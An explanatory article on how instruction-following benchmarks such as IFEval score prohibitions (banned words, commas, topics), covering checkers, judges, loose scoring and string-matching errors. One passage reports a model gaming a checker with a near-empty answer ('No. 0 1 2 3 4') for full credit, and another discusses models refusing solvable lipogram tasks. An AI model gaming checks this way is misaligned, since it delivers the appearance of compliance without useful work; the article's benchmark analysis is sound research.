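# Measuring whether language models obey prohibitions in instruction-following benchmarks

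## What counts as a prohibition, and how a benchmark tests one

An instruction-following benchmark is a set of prompts and a scoring procedure used to measure how often a language model does what a prompt asks. Many prompts also state what the answer must leave out, such as a word, a punctuation mark, a layout, or a subject. Such an instruction is a prohibition, and whatever it rules out is the forbidden item. Research papers also call a prohibition a negative constraint or an exclusion constraint.

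Companies that build products on language models write prohibitions into the products' standing instructions. *DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) describes rules against leaking personal data, discussing competitors or off-limits topics, and revealing internal tools. These rules differ between customers, so a model has to pick them up from the prompt each time and can't learn them once.

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. It may respond to a request with more requests, since one request often follows another in its training text. Further training to follow instructions, usually in stages, turns it into a tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked better, and shifts the model towards the better one; the best-known methods are reinforcement learning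 from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's own answers, and the score is the reward. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) note in *LIFT* that early work on instruction following relied on SFT or RLHF, while more recent efforts reuse the benchmarks' own scoring programs as rewards. If a benchmark's program misjudges whether a prohibition was obeyed, the mistake can therefore affect the training of later models.

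### What a prohibition can forbid

The simplest prohibitions forbid particular words. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction. One type lists words that the response must not contain, and another bans commas. Later punctuation bans include those on full stops and exclamation marks in the constraint tables of *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026). A prohibition can also forbid a single letter. A sample prompt in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) asks for a short essay about renewable energy without the letter "e".

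Format prohibitions ban features of the answer's layout, such as bullet points, headings or tables. Topic prohibitions restrict what the answer is about, and they are the hardest to define because a topic can be expressed in many different words. Li and colleagues designed part of their test around this difficulty. They had a language model rewrite questions that invite a forbidden disclosure until the wording looked harmless, although a full answer could still reveal the secret. A model that has only learned to avoid certain keywords should fail on these rewritten questions.

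Some instructions forbid things without being phrased as prohibitions. "Only in English" forbids every other language, "at most 100 words" forbids a 101st, and an instruction to finish with an exact phrase usually means that nothing may come after it. How many prohibitions a benchmark contains depends heavily on whether these count. Of IFEval's 25 instruction types, two are outright bans (forbidden words and commas). Four more include a ban alongside another requirement: no other language, no capital letters, no words after the closing phrase, and nothing before the repeated request. A generous count goes from these six to nine by adding "capital letters only", which rules out lowercase letters, and the "at most" versions of the word and sentence limits. The count could go higher still, since "exactly five bullet points" also forbids a sixth.

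Benchmarks differ in what they count as a prohibition. Li and colleagues say that IFEval and FollowBench, a suite that adds constraints one at a time, contain few outright prohibitions, which is correct under a narrow definition. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists negative constraints as a separate category, alongside length, format and tone. The scoring guide in *RuCL* (2026) puts "No more than 3 sentences" under length but "Do not explain" under negative constraints, explaining that the output must contain only the answer, although both instructions limit what the model may add. Scores for "negative constraints" on two benchmarks can therefore measure rather different things. Bans classed as other kinds of constraint also require different skills, since stopping at 100 words requires counting and leaving out commas does not.

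### Code or judge

In these benchmarks, either a checker or a judge decides whether an answer obeys the instruction. A checker is a small program that works from the text alone, and a judge is a second language model that receives the answer and the instruction and returns a verdict.

Checkers test bans on words, letters and punctuation, since a program can search a text for a string of characters without error. They also test many of the disguised bans and most format bans, because bullet points and headings leave marks at the start of a line. Language is a slightly odd case because real sentences can include foreign names. Google Research's *instructions test*, a file of test cases for IFEval's checkers, requires "Today we visit the Louvre" to pass as English.

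Bans on a topic, a tone or giving advice need a judge, because whether an answer breaks them depends on its meaning. He et al. break each prompt into separate criteria and have a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, decide whether the answer meets each one. ComplexBench, another benchmark with exclusions among its constraints, combines rule-based checks with a judge.

How a benchmark divides its prompts between code and a judge affects what it can measure. *CTGBench* (Weng, Weng and Cheng) scores 97.1% of its 1,837 evaluation prompts with code and the rest with a judge. When the two disagree on a prompt that code can settle, it uses the code's result. That is sensible for a ban on the letter "e", but a benchmark with so few judged prompts can measure little about bans on topics. A model that does well under one method also may not do well under the other. *ComplexIF* (2026) scores one set of tasks by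 program and another by judge. In its case studies, the strongest model on the program-scored tasks missed an instruction about meaning, and the strongest on the judged tasks missed one about format.

Judges also make mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators and found an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

### One prompt, from request to score

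A prompt might read, "Describe an evening in Paris. Do not use the word 'wine', do not use bullet points, and do not discuss prices." It contains one request and three prohibitions, on a word, a format and a topic.

Suppose the model's answer is three lines long. The first line is, "The lamps come on along the Seine, and at the next table a couple are comparing two wines from the Loire." The second is dialogue, which the model introduces with a hyphen, much as French novels use a dash, "- Another glass? asks the waiter." The third is, "They shake their heads; dinner has already cost them more than the train from Lyon."

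The benchmark now needs three verdicts, on the word, the format and the prices. Google Research's test cases show that IFEval's word checker ignores capitals, so "power" breaks a ban on "POWER", but matches whole words only, so "Transformer" does not break a ban on "TRANSFORM". If the benchmark's checker works the same way, "wines" does not break a ban on "wine", and the answer passes. For the format, a checker can count bullet points and require zero. IFEval's bullet counter accepts any line that opens with an asterisk or a hyphen, even with no space after it, so the waiter's question counts as a bullet and the answer fails. A judge checks for prices and should flag the remark about what dinner cost.

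| Prohibition | Method | Benchmark's verdict | A reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "wine" | Checker, whole words | Obeyed | Broken |
| Bullet points | Checker, line openings | Broken | Obeyed |
| Prices | Judge | Broken | Broken |

The verdict on "wine" is a false pass, because the benchmark reports compliance for an answer that breaks the prohibition as a reader would understand it. The verdict on bullet points is a false violation, because the benchmark reports non-compliance for an answer that a reader would accept. Judges can make both errors too. A judge that looks only for currency signs would miss the remark about dinner, and one that checks for single words might flag a "priceless" view.

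The prompt leaves open whether a ban on "wine" also covers "wines". Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Don't Say It!*, a study of the game Taboo, in which players describe a target word without using any of the related words on a list. Their prompt banned the listed words and any word with the same root, and they counted the two kinds of violation separately. One model, gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched on, complied on 97.4% of the cards, and all its remaining violations were words that shared a root with a listed word, which an exact-word search would have missed.

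Benchmarks turn verdicts into scores in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that the model followed, here one in three. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction, so this prompt counts as a failure. The two scores can differ widely. Across the 15 models Vasileva tested, answers to prompts with eight constraints of various kinds satisfied about 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. For prohibitions, instruction-level accuracy broken down by instruction type is usually more useful, because a prompt-level failure may have nothing to do with the prohibition.

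A reader marking the Paris answer would also arrive at one in three. The total looks accurate only because two of the three verdicts behind it are wrong in opposite directions.

### Why forbidding differs from requiring

If the prompt had demanded the word "wine", a checker could stop at the first occurrence. A ban offers no such shortcut, since it is a claim about the entire answer. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, a method for steering a model's word choices as it writes, put this formally. They treat a ban as the logical negation of a requirement. For a single word $b$ and an answer made up of the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, that gives:

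$$\text{required: } \exists k \; (w_k = b) \qquad\qquad \text{banned: } \forall k \; (w_k \neq b)$$

One matching position is enough to meet the requirement. The ban has to hold at every position.

The difference between requiring a word and banning one matters while the model is still writing. The model can add a required word at any point, and the requirement then stays satisfied whatever follows. A ban is satisfied from the start, but any later word can break it, and nothing written afterwards can repair it. If the word "wine" is banned, an answer that avoids it for 400 words still fails if it appears in the last sentence.

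A longer answer therefore has more chances to include a required word, but also more chances to include a banned one. In a simplified model where each word independently has the same probability $p$ of being the banned one, an answer of $n$ words avoids it with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, that probability is about 90% for 100 words and 61% for 500. Real text is more complicated, but the effect of length is in the same direction.

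An empty response breaks no prohibitions, so Google Research's scoring code for IFEval fails any blank response, whatever the checker returns. But the code would still give 100% to the one-word response "Lovely.", which obeys all three prohibitions in the Paris prompt without describing anything.

Models do produce answers close to this. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with no added conditions, and a panel of language-model judges rated the quality of its answer 9.33 out of 10. When they added the condition that the answer contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which received full credit from the checker but a quality rating of only 2.00. That condition at least required the model to produce five numbers, while a ban doesn't require the answer to contain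 anything in particular.

Some newer benchmarks penalize answers that follow the rules but are not useful. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, 600 of the 700 test cases are designed to elicit a violation and 100 are ordinary questions unrelated to the ban, so a model that refuses everything fails the ordinary ones. Goldstein and colleagues base most of the score on what each section of a document has to cover, and an answer that meets every formatting rule but has no real content scores close to zero.

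IFEval has no such device. Beyond the rule about blank responses, its only protection is whatever else a prompt happens to require. Inspect Evals' *IFEval* page, part of a UK government collection of ready-to-run tests, reproduces an item requiring a summary of more than 300 words about Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with at least three highlighted sections and no commas. The minimum length gives the model many chances to use a comma by mistake. A comma ban on a one-line slogan would be a much easier test, but IFEval would give it the same weight.

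## How IFEval checks forbidden words and commas in code

IFEval scores every answer with a short public program instead of a judge model, so anyone who reads the code can work out in advance which answers will pass. When Zhou and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2023, they limited it to "verifiable instructions", meaning instructions that a simple program can check. They did this because human evaluation was slow and hard to reproduce, and a judge was only as reliable as the model behind it.

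### Building the prompts

The easiest way to build such a benchmark would be to take a request like "write an essay" and attach a few instructions to it. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with that. The instructions might conflict, for example if one asked for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. A model might also do well only because it handled one particular phrasing well. They built the prompts in four steps instead:

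1. They generated base requests and appended one to three randomly chosen instructions to each.
2. They used few-shot prompting, in which a language model sees a few worked examples before its task, to find illogical prompts, and removed them.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to reword each prompt.
4. They checked and edited every prompt by hand.

The final 541 prompts vary in wording. One is for a riddle "without using any commas", and another includes the sentence "Commas are not allowed in the song."

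The code also has a table of instruction types that should not appear in the same prompt. Comma bans are not combined with requests for JSON, a data format that uses commas to separate entries. Word bans are not combined with the instruction to repeat the request before answering, presumably because the request names the banned word. The table does allow word bans with JSON, and this combination causes a problem in at least one prompt.

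The topic makes many of the banned words likely. A post about a flea market must avoid "flea", a song by a rock band must avoid "rock", and a children's story about learning to ride a bike must avoid both "can" and "ride". Other banned words are easy to avoid. One prompt asks for a story about commandos at night and bans "coop", "killings", "dead" and "night". Few models would use "coop" in that story anyway, but the four words count as one instruction, so a response that uses "night" even once fails it.

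Of the first 45 prompts in the public dataset, six ban commas and three ban particular words. At that rate, roughly 100 of the 541 prompts contain one of these outright bans. Partial bans are more common. Among the same 45 prompts, five require lowercase letters only, four fix the closing words, three require the model to repeat the request first, and two allow only one language. Each type therefore has a few dozen items at most, and a single answer can move the score for word bans or comma bans by more than one percentage point.

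### The forbidden-word checker

The public dataset stores the banned words alongside each prompt. The checker takes that list and works as follows:

1. It removes duplicates and sorts the words.
2. For each word, it builds the search pattern `\b` + word + `\b`, in which `\b` stands for the edge of a word.
3. It searches the whole answer for the pattern, ignoring capitals.
4. It reports a violation at the first match. If no word on the list matches, it reports compliance.

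An "edge" is any point where a letter, digit or underscore meets something else, such as a space, a hyphen or the end of the text. A ban on "power" therefore catches "power-hungry" and "power's", but not "powers" or "powerful".

The test cases from Google Research (2024) show that this was a deliberate choice. One of them bans "TRANSFORM" and "GENE" but passes a text containing "Transformer" and "generation". The text should pass the ban on "GENE", which a plain search would wrongly find inside "generation". Passing "Transformer" is more debatable because the word comes from "transform", but the checker can't distinguish a related word from a coincidence of spelling.

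The choice matters for some of IFEval's prompts. One asks for a German translation of a sentence about a friend who was "not very smart" and bans the word "schlau" (smart). The answer "nicht sehr schlau" breaks the ban, but "kein schlauer Mann" (not a smart man) passes because German adds an ending to an adjective before a noun.

IFEval uses a different rule for words that an answer must contain. The checker for required keywords also ignores capitals, but its pattern has no word edges, so it accepts the keyword inside a longer word. The checker that counts how often a word appears does the same. One occurrence of "Transformer" can therefore count as "transform" or not, depending on the instruction:

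| Instruction about "transform" | Does "Transformer" count? | Consequence for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Include it | Yes | Meets the requirement |
| Do not include it | No | Does not break the ban |
| Use it fewer than three times | Yes | Uses up part of the allowance |

The rule favours the model on requirements and outright bans but works against it on upper limits, sometimes severely when the word is short. One prompt asks for a cover letter that uses the word "the" at most once. A letter that never uses "the" would still fail if it contained the phrase "working together with other engineers", because "together" and "other" both contain those three letters.

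### The comma checker and the partial bans

The comma checker is a single line of code that fails any answer containing the character ",". It makes no exception for numbers, so a summary of a medieval battle fails if it mentions "10,000 men". It also misses the separate comma characters used in Chinese and Arabic. In English prose, though, the test is about as unambiguous as a test of a prohibition can be, because a comma has no plural or synonyms and readers rarely disagree about whether a text contains one.

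The code enforces some partial bans more fully than others. It fully enforces the ban on capital letters in lowercase answers, so a single capital anywhere is a violation. The closing-phrase checker trims spaces and quotation marks from the ends of the answer and then requires the text to finish with the phrase. Any words after the phrase break the rule, as in a Google Research test case that continues with "Paris is cool." The checker for repeating the request also fails an answer that opens with a greeting.

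The language checker enforces much less. The instruction forbids any other language, but the code only runs a language detector on the whole answer and compares its best guess with the required language. A French sentence in a long English essay would normally pass. An answer also passes if the detector cannot identify any language. The score therefore reflects whether the answer is mainly in the required language, and barely tests the ban on other languages.

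Upper limits all work the same way. The dataset stores "at most 150 words" as "less than 151", and the checker counts and compares. The "less than" option exists for keywords, letters and words in capitals as well as for words and sentences, so even the generous count of nine prohibitive types leaves some out. One of these limits is close to a ban. A prompt for a logic quiz about a chesterfield allows the letter "t" at most once, and the word "chesterfield" already contains one.

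### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval scores every answer twice. Strict scoring applies the checker to the answer exactly as the model wrote it. For an answer $r$ and an instruction $i$:

$$\text{strict}(r,i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r \text{ is not blank and passes the checker for } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zhou and colleagues found that this was sometimes too harsh. Their example is a model that has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, a simple formatting language, then stop the checker from finding a match. Loose scoring deals with such cases by testing eight versions of the answer, $T_1(r)$ to $T_8(r)$, and accepting the best result:

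$$\text{loose}(r,i)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8}\ \text{strict}(T_t(r),i)$$

The eight versions come from combining three edits: removing asterisks, deleting the first line and deleting the last line. The line deletions are meant to remove openings like "Sure, here it is:" and closings like "Hope it helps." One version is the unedited answer, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

One IFEval prompt asks for a parody of "Ars Poetica" and bans the word "parody" throughout the response. Suppose a model replies with four lines. The first is "Here is my parody:", and the other three are verse that never uses the word. Strict scoring finds "parody" in the first line and reports a violation. Loose scoring produces these results:

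| Lines deleted | What remains | Asterisks kept | Asterisks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Introduction and all the verse | Broken | Broken |
| First | All the verse | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Last | Introduction and two lines of verse | Broken | Broken |
| First and last | Two lines of verse | Obeyed | Obeyed |

The answer passes because four of the eight versions obey the ban and only one has to. This is a false pass, because the prompt banned the word from the entire response, which includes the introduction. Someone who only wanted the poem might still agree that the answer should pass.

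Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring is likely to create false passes. Their example is an answer that breaks a word-count instruction until deleting its first line brings it into range. They treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. A comment in Google Research's scoring script describes the loose test as an upper bound.

The problem is worse for prohibitions than for most other instructions. Deleting a line can remove a comma but never add one, so the deletions can only help an answer obey a ban. They can't help it meet an instruction like "mention the river at least three times", and may remove some of the mentions it needs. Loose scoring was meant to forgive harmless formatting, but it also excuses violations of a ban in the first and last lines of an answer, such as the comma in the stock opening "Sure, here it is:".

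With the eight versions, an answer that has text between its first and last lines passes a comma ban if that text has no commas, even if the first and last lines contain them. The code splits the answer only at line breaks, so a whole paragraph usually counts as one line. In a three-paragraph letter, loose scoring therefore checks only the middle paragraph for commas. A two-paragraph letter passes if either paragraph has none.

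The check for blank text stops one-line answers from automatically passing every outright ban under loose scoring. Deleting the only line of such an answer leaves an empty text, which contains no banned words.

Loose scoring also tests each instruction separately, so different instructions can pass on different versions of the same answer. For example, the prompt about Raymond III requires at least 300 words, three highlighted sections and no commas. Suppose an answer has the three sections and 320 words, and its only comma is in a 30-word first line. The full answer is long enough but contains a comma. Without the first line, it has no commas but only 290 words. Loose scoring passes the length instruction on the full answer and the comma ban on the shortened one, so it counts the prompt as fully followed even though no version follows every instruction.

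Loose scoring occasionally gives the better result. The flea market prompt requires the post to be in JSON but bans the words "JSON" and "flea". Chat models often put JSON in a code block whose opening line has the label "json". IFEval's format checker strips that label before testing the format, but its word checker doesn't, so strict scoring counts the label as a banned word, even though it isn't part of the post itself. Loose scoring deletes the line and passes the answer. Such cases are rare enough that strict accuracy is still the better measure of whether a model obeys prohibitions.

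### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts and PaLM 2 S in 43.1%. Loose scoring raised these figures to 79.3% and 47.0%, a gain of 13 prompts for GPT-4 and 21 for PaLM 2 S. Zhou and colleagues warned against comparing the two models directly because their sizes differed so much.

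Models have improved a great deal since then. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 of them on IFEval++, an extended version of the benchmark. According to *IFEval Benchmark*, a reference page on systems-analysis.ru, GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts in that study, and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, scored 92.1%. Newer models have appeared since those December 2025 results, but GPT-5 had already left little room for improvement, failing about 22 of the 541 prompts.

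Some of the remaining failures may come from errors in the benchmark. According to the same page, IFEval++ found a small number of faulty prompts in the original, including some whose wording did not match the stored settings and some whose instructions no answer could satisfy together. One example in the code is a prompt that asks for a tweet with no capital letters and at least four hashtags, but uses the letter-counting checker for the hashtags. That checker accepts only the letters a to z, and when given any other character, it counts a randomly chosen letter instead. A model could therefore obey the ban on capitals and still fail the prompt because its tweet had too few of that letter.

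IFEval++ also tests whether models still score well when the prompts change slightly. It expands each of the 541 prompts into a group of ten by rewording it, adding irrelevant material or changing a detail of the task or the instruction. A model gets credit for a group only if it succeeds on all ten. GPT-5's score falls to 78.4% on this measure, and Llama's to 71.0%.

Part of that fall is arithmetic. A model that succeeded on 95.9% of prompts, with its failures scattered at random, would get through all ten in a group only about 66% of the time:

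$$0.959^{10} \approx 0.66$$

GPT-5 did better than that, which suggests that its failures cluster in particular groups. Small changes in wording do cause failures, but the drop from 95.9% to 78.4% exaggerates how erratic the model is.

IFEval scores from different publications may not be comparable. Each evaluation produces four figures, strict and loose accuracy at both the prompt level and the instruction level. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four. For GPT-4 in 2023, the four figures ranged from 76.9% to 85.4% on the same set of answers, with an average of 81.3%. The code also varies. Inspect Evals uses a modified copy of the official program, and the IFEval++ study used slightly corrected prompts and checkers.

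Another source of variation is whether the graded text includes the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and systems-analysis.ru recommends stating whether it does. This matters especially for bans, because a model that reminds itself not to use the word "flea" uses the word in its reasoning. If the checker receives that reasoning along with the answer, the model can fail even when its answer obeys the ban.

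An overall score is also a poor measure of how well a model obeys prohibitions. GPT-5 scored 95.9% overall, with 22 failures. If roughly 100 prompts contain a comma ban or a word ban, GPT-5 could have obeyed those bans anywhere from about four times in five, if all 22 failures were on them, to every time, if none were.

Answering that question requires a breakdown by instruction type. Zhou and colleagues plotted one for the two models they tested but did not give the numbers. The scoring script from Google Research prints accuracy for each of the 25 instruction types and for the nine groups they belong to, so anyone who runs it can see the scores for the two outright bans. The "Keywords" group combines forbidden words with required words, word counts and letter counts, so a model could score well there while ignoring many of its word bans. The "Punctuation" group contains only the comma ban,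 so a published score for that group measures compliance with that ban alone.

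## Where string matching misjudges compliance

Comma bans are easy to score because a comma has only one form. Word bans are harder because a string search doesn't account for plurals, second meanings or closely related words. Suppose a prompt reads, "Describe a garden in June. Do not use the word 'rose'," and the checker searches for the whole word and ignores case, as IFEval's does. It will pass a response that mentions only "roses", and fail one that has no roses in it but says "the sun rose".

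### False passes

Each of these sentences puts a rose in the garden, and the search finds nothing in any of them.

| What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|
| An inflected form | "Roses cover the south wall." |
| A synonym | "Eglantine covers the south wall." |
| A misspelling | "A white roze covers the south wall." |
| Spaced-out letters | "A white r o s e covers the south wall." |
| A translation | "A white rosa covers the south wall." |
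| A description | "The thorny flower of Valentine's Day covers the south wall." |

Inflected forms matter most because they appear in ordinary writing, without any attempt at evasion. Models produce disguised spellings less often. When Vasileva prohibited repeating any word in an answer, she found ten passing answers in which the model had written characters as Unicode escape codes, so the checker counted a repeated word as new.

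Formatting can also accidentally hide a banned word. Markdown allows underscores for italics, and IFEval's pattern treats an underscore as part of a word, so "\_rose\_" passes a ban on "rose". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why bans backfire, avoids this problem by counting a match wherever the word has no letter or digit directly before or after it.

Synonyms, translations and descriptions of a banned word break a prohibition only if it covers the topic and not just the word. A user who wrote "do not mention roses" has reason to object to "eglantine", a kind of rose, but a user who wrote "do not use the word 'rose'" has little reason to. A benchmark that stores only a list of words scores responses to both prompts the same way, so bans on a topic need a judge.

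### False violations

The search also fails answers that most readers would accept.

| What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule, quoted back | "Here is the garden, without the word 'rose':" |
| An explained refusal | "I can't describe this garden without the word 'rose'." |
| Another sense of the word | "The sun rose over the lawn." |
| A proper name | "My aunt Rose planted the lavender." |
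| A match made by case folding | "The seeds came from the US." (under a ban on "us") |

Case folding treats capital and small letters as the same. A checker needs it because "Rose" at the start of a sentence may still be the flower, but it also removes the difference between "US" and "us". The correct folding depends on the language. Turkish has a dotted i (i, İ) and a dotless i (ı, I), which an ordinary case-insensitive search confuses. A ban on "sinir" (nerve) would then wrongly flag "SINIR" (border). *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), a set of exam questions, handles the two letters explicitly for this reason.

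Quoting the rule back is a borderline case, because the answer mentions the banned word without using it to describe anything, and many users would not mind. But some prompts forbid even that. Under Vasileva's letter ban, the letter must not appear "anywhere", with "No exceptions." An answer that restates this rule breaks it, so the checker is correct to mark a violation. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the score as a measure of how well the model can write without the letter.

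Refusals are harder to classify because the model has not attempted the task. The search scores them by their wording, reporting a violation if the refusal contains the forbidden item and compliance if the model replies only "Sorry, I can't help with that."

### What refusals do to a ranking

In her August 2026 study of 36 types of constraint, Vasileva collected 5,267 failed lipograms (texts meant to avoid a particular letter) from 15 models and sorted them into four groups. In genuine violations, the model attempted the text and used the letter. In restatements, it used the letter while repeating the rule. In refusals, it used the letter while explaining that the task was impossible. The fourth group, a small remainder, came from case folding.

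The table lists the models from fewest failures to most. The two rank columns are calculated from her counts.

| Model | All failures | Genuine | Restatement | Refusal | Case | Rank, all failures | Rank, genuine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 76 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 72 | 46 | 28 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
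| Claude 4.6 Opus | 189 | 156 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 144 | 3 | 56 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 288 | 235 | 52 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 409 | 409 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 | 427 | 427 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 34 | 0 | 397 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 456 | 394 | 46 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 465 | 455 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
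| Llama 3.1 70B | 485 | 485 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 50 | 0 | 443 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 511 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 566 | 30 | 3 | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 5,267 | 4,022 | 210 | 989 | 46 | | |

Nearly a quarter of the failures were not genuine violations, and the share varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused in about 90% of their failed cases, while DeepSeek refused in under 1% and the three Llama models never refused. GPT-5.2 had the 13th-fewest raw failures, just behind Llama 3.1 70B, but the third-fewest genuine violations, about a tenth as many as that Llama model.

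Counting only genuine violations goes too far the other way, since a model could rank first by refusing everything. It is fairer to compare models on the prompts they attempted. Vasileva reports a pass rate of 51% for the letter ban across all models, which implies roughly 700 such prompts for each. GPT-5.2 refused at least 443 of them, so it attempted about 270 at most and broke the ban in 50, or nearly one in five. Flash-Lite attempted almost all of its prompts and broke the ban in about one in nine. By this measure, Flash-Lite did better than GPT-5.2 and about as well as GPT-5.4 Pro. The comparison is still imperfect, because the GPT models may have refused the hardest prompts. The safest approach is to report how often each model refused, how often it answered and obeyed the ban, and how often it answered and broke it.

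The count of genuine violations is also less certain than it looks, because it may still include some restatements of the rule. Vasileva sorted the failures with a program whose first version found only eight restatements. When she read five of the top-ranked "genuine" failures, she found that the model was talking about the rule in four of them. A broader search pattern raised the number of restatements to 114, and the published table has 210.

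String matching may also misjudge compliance when it scores a model's reasoning along with its answer. The benchmark requires models to put the answer between two tags and scores only the text inside, but it scores the whole response if the tags are missing. DeepSeek left them out in about 27% of its responses, Kimi in a third and Gemini 3.1 Pro in over half. The scored text could then include the model's reasoning, which often names the banned letter. DeepSeek's last place may therefore be partly an artefact of the scoring. Its first violation typically came about 1% of the way into the text, which fits this explanation, although Vasileva interprets such early violations as a failure to avoid the letter from the outset.

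### Related forms in the game of Taboo

The most serious false passes occur when an exact search misses an inflected form of a prohibited word, and the July 2026 Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues shows how many it can miss. They copied 194 Italian cards from the board game and asked each model to describe the target word in at most 30 words, without using the listed words or any related to them. They then searched for related forms with a lemmatiser, which reduces a word to its dictionary form, and a stemmer, which cuts off its ending.

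They tested Google's gemma-3-4b-it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the latter with its reasoning switched on and off.

| Model | Obeyed the rules | Used a listed word | Used only a related form | Named the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 91.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | 72.2% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | 97.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

An exact search would have given a violation rate of 2.6% for Gemma and 16.0% for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. The true rates under the rules of the game were 7.2% and 24.7%. The error therefore changes the comparison between models as well as each model's score.

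In Candussio and colleagues' results table, the reasoning model used a listed word on about two cards and a related form alone on about one. The table therefore does not support their statement that the model's remaining violations were all related forms. On two more cards, the model ran out of space before producing a description. Both kinds of violation fell by about 94%, so the figures are not evidence that reasoning helps less with related forms.

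It is less clear how much of that fall came from reasoning, because the researchers applied a repetition penalty only when reasoning was on, to stop the model from repeating itself. Such a penalty lowers the probability of words that have already appeared, and common implementations include words in the prompt. The forbidden words were in the prompt, so the penalty may have helped suppress them.

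The study also shows that a model can obey a word list and still ruin the answer by naming the target word. The prompt did not forbid the target because the researchers wanted to see how often models would use it anyway. Under ordinary prompting, models rarely did. When the researchers instead blocked the forbidden words and related words during generation, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning named the target on 17.5% of cards. With reasoning, it did so on 7.7% or 12.4%, depending on the blocking method. A checker that looked only for the words listed on the card would pass all of those descriptions.

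A third method altered Gemma's internal activations to suppress the forbidden concepts. It worked poorly, with listed words in 31.4% of descriptions. Of its descriptions that the researchers showed to human guessers, about 45% slipped into another language, most often English, French or Spanish, so the Italian word list could miss forbidden words in them.

### Evasion by inflection

The problem grows with the number of forms a word can take. Most English nouns have a singular, a plural and a possessive. Czech nouns also change with their role in the sentence, and adjectives change to match them. *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (2021) gives the example of "radikální" (radical), which becomes "radikálnější" (more radical) in a translation. A search for the dictionary form misses the comparative, even if it allows matches inside longer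 words, because the ending replaces the final "í".

Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) studied word bans in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*. Their systems translated from English into Czech while avoiding listed words, either to produce a paraphrase or to correct errors in a first translation. During generation, one method discarded candidate translations that contained a banned word, and another made the word less likely. A third method trained the model to read a list of banned words after the source sentence.

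With this third method, when the researchers banned every word of the first translation that was absent from a human reference translation, only 8% of the banned words reappeared, for an apparent compliance rate of 92%. The measure matched exact words, ignoring only capitalization, so it counted a banned word with a new ending as avoided. The systems did evade bans this way. Jon and colleagues tried training the model on stems instead of dictionary forms, so that one entry on the list would stand for every form of the word. This helped, but the evasions continued in many cases. Today's language models may evade bans less often than these small translation systems from 2023, but the measure would have the same flaw with any model.

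*MaXIFE* (2025), an instruction-following benchmark in 23 languages, counts plurals and other suffixed forms as violations, so "cats" breaks a ban on "cat". However, an answer with one forbidden word still gets 0.7 points out of 1, and an answer with two gets 0.1. A model that broke every ban exactly once would score 70%, so the average score isn't the share of answers that obeyed.

### Word edges in other scripts

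IFEval's pattern also depends on detecting where words begin and end. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Python, the language IFEval's checkers are written in, treats Chinese characters as letters. A whole-word search for 酒 (wine) therefore finds no word boundary around the character in 喝酒吧 ("let's drink"), and the checker reports compliance. The search would match 酒 only if it had punctuation, a space, or the start or end of the text on each side.

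Hindi has spaces between words, but Python does not treat its vowel signs as part of a word. पानी (pānī, water) ends in a vowel sign, so the pattern does not match a word boundary between it and the following space, and a ban on the word would never catch it in ordinary text. Another word for water, जल (jal), ends in a consonant. The pattern matches a word boundary between that consonant and any vowel sign after it, so a ban on जल would also catch जला (jalā, burnt). A benchmark that kept IFEval's code and only translated its prompts would make both errors.

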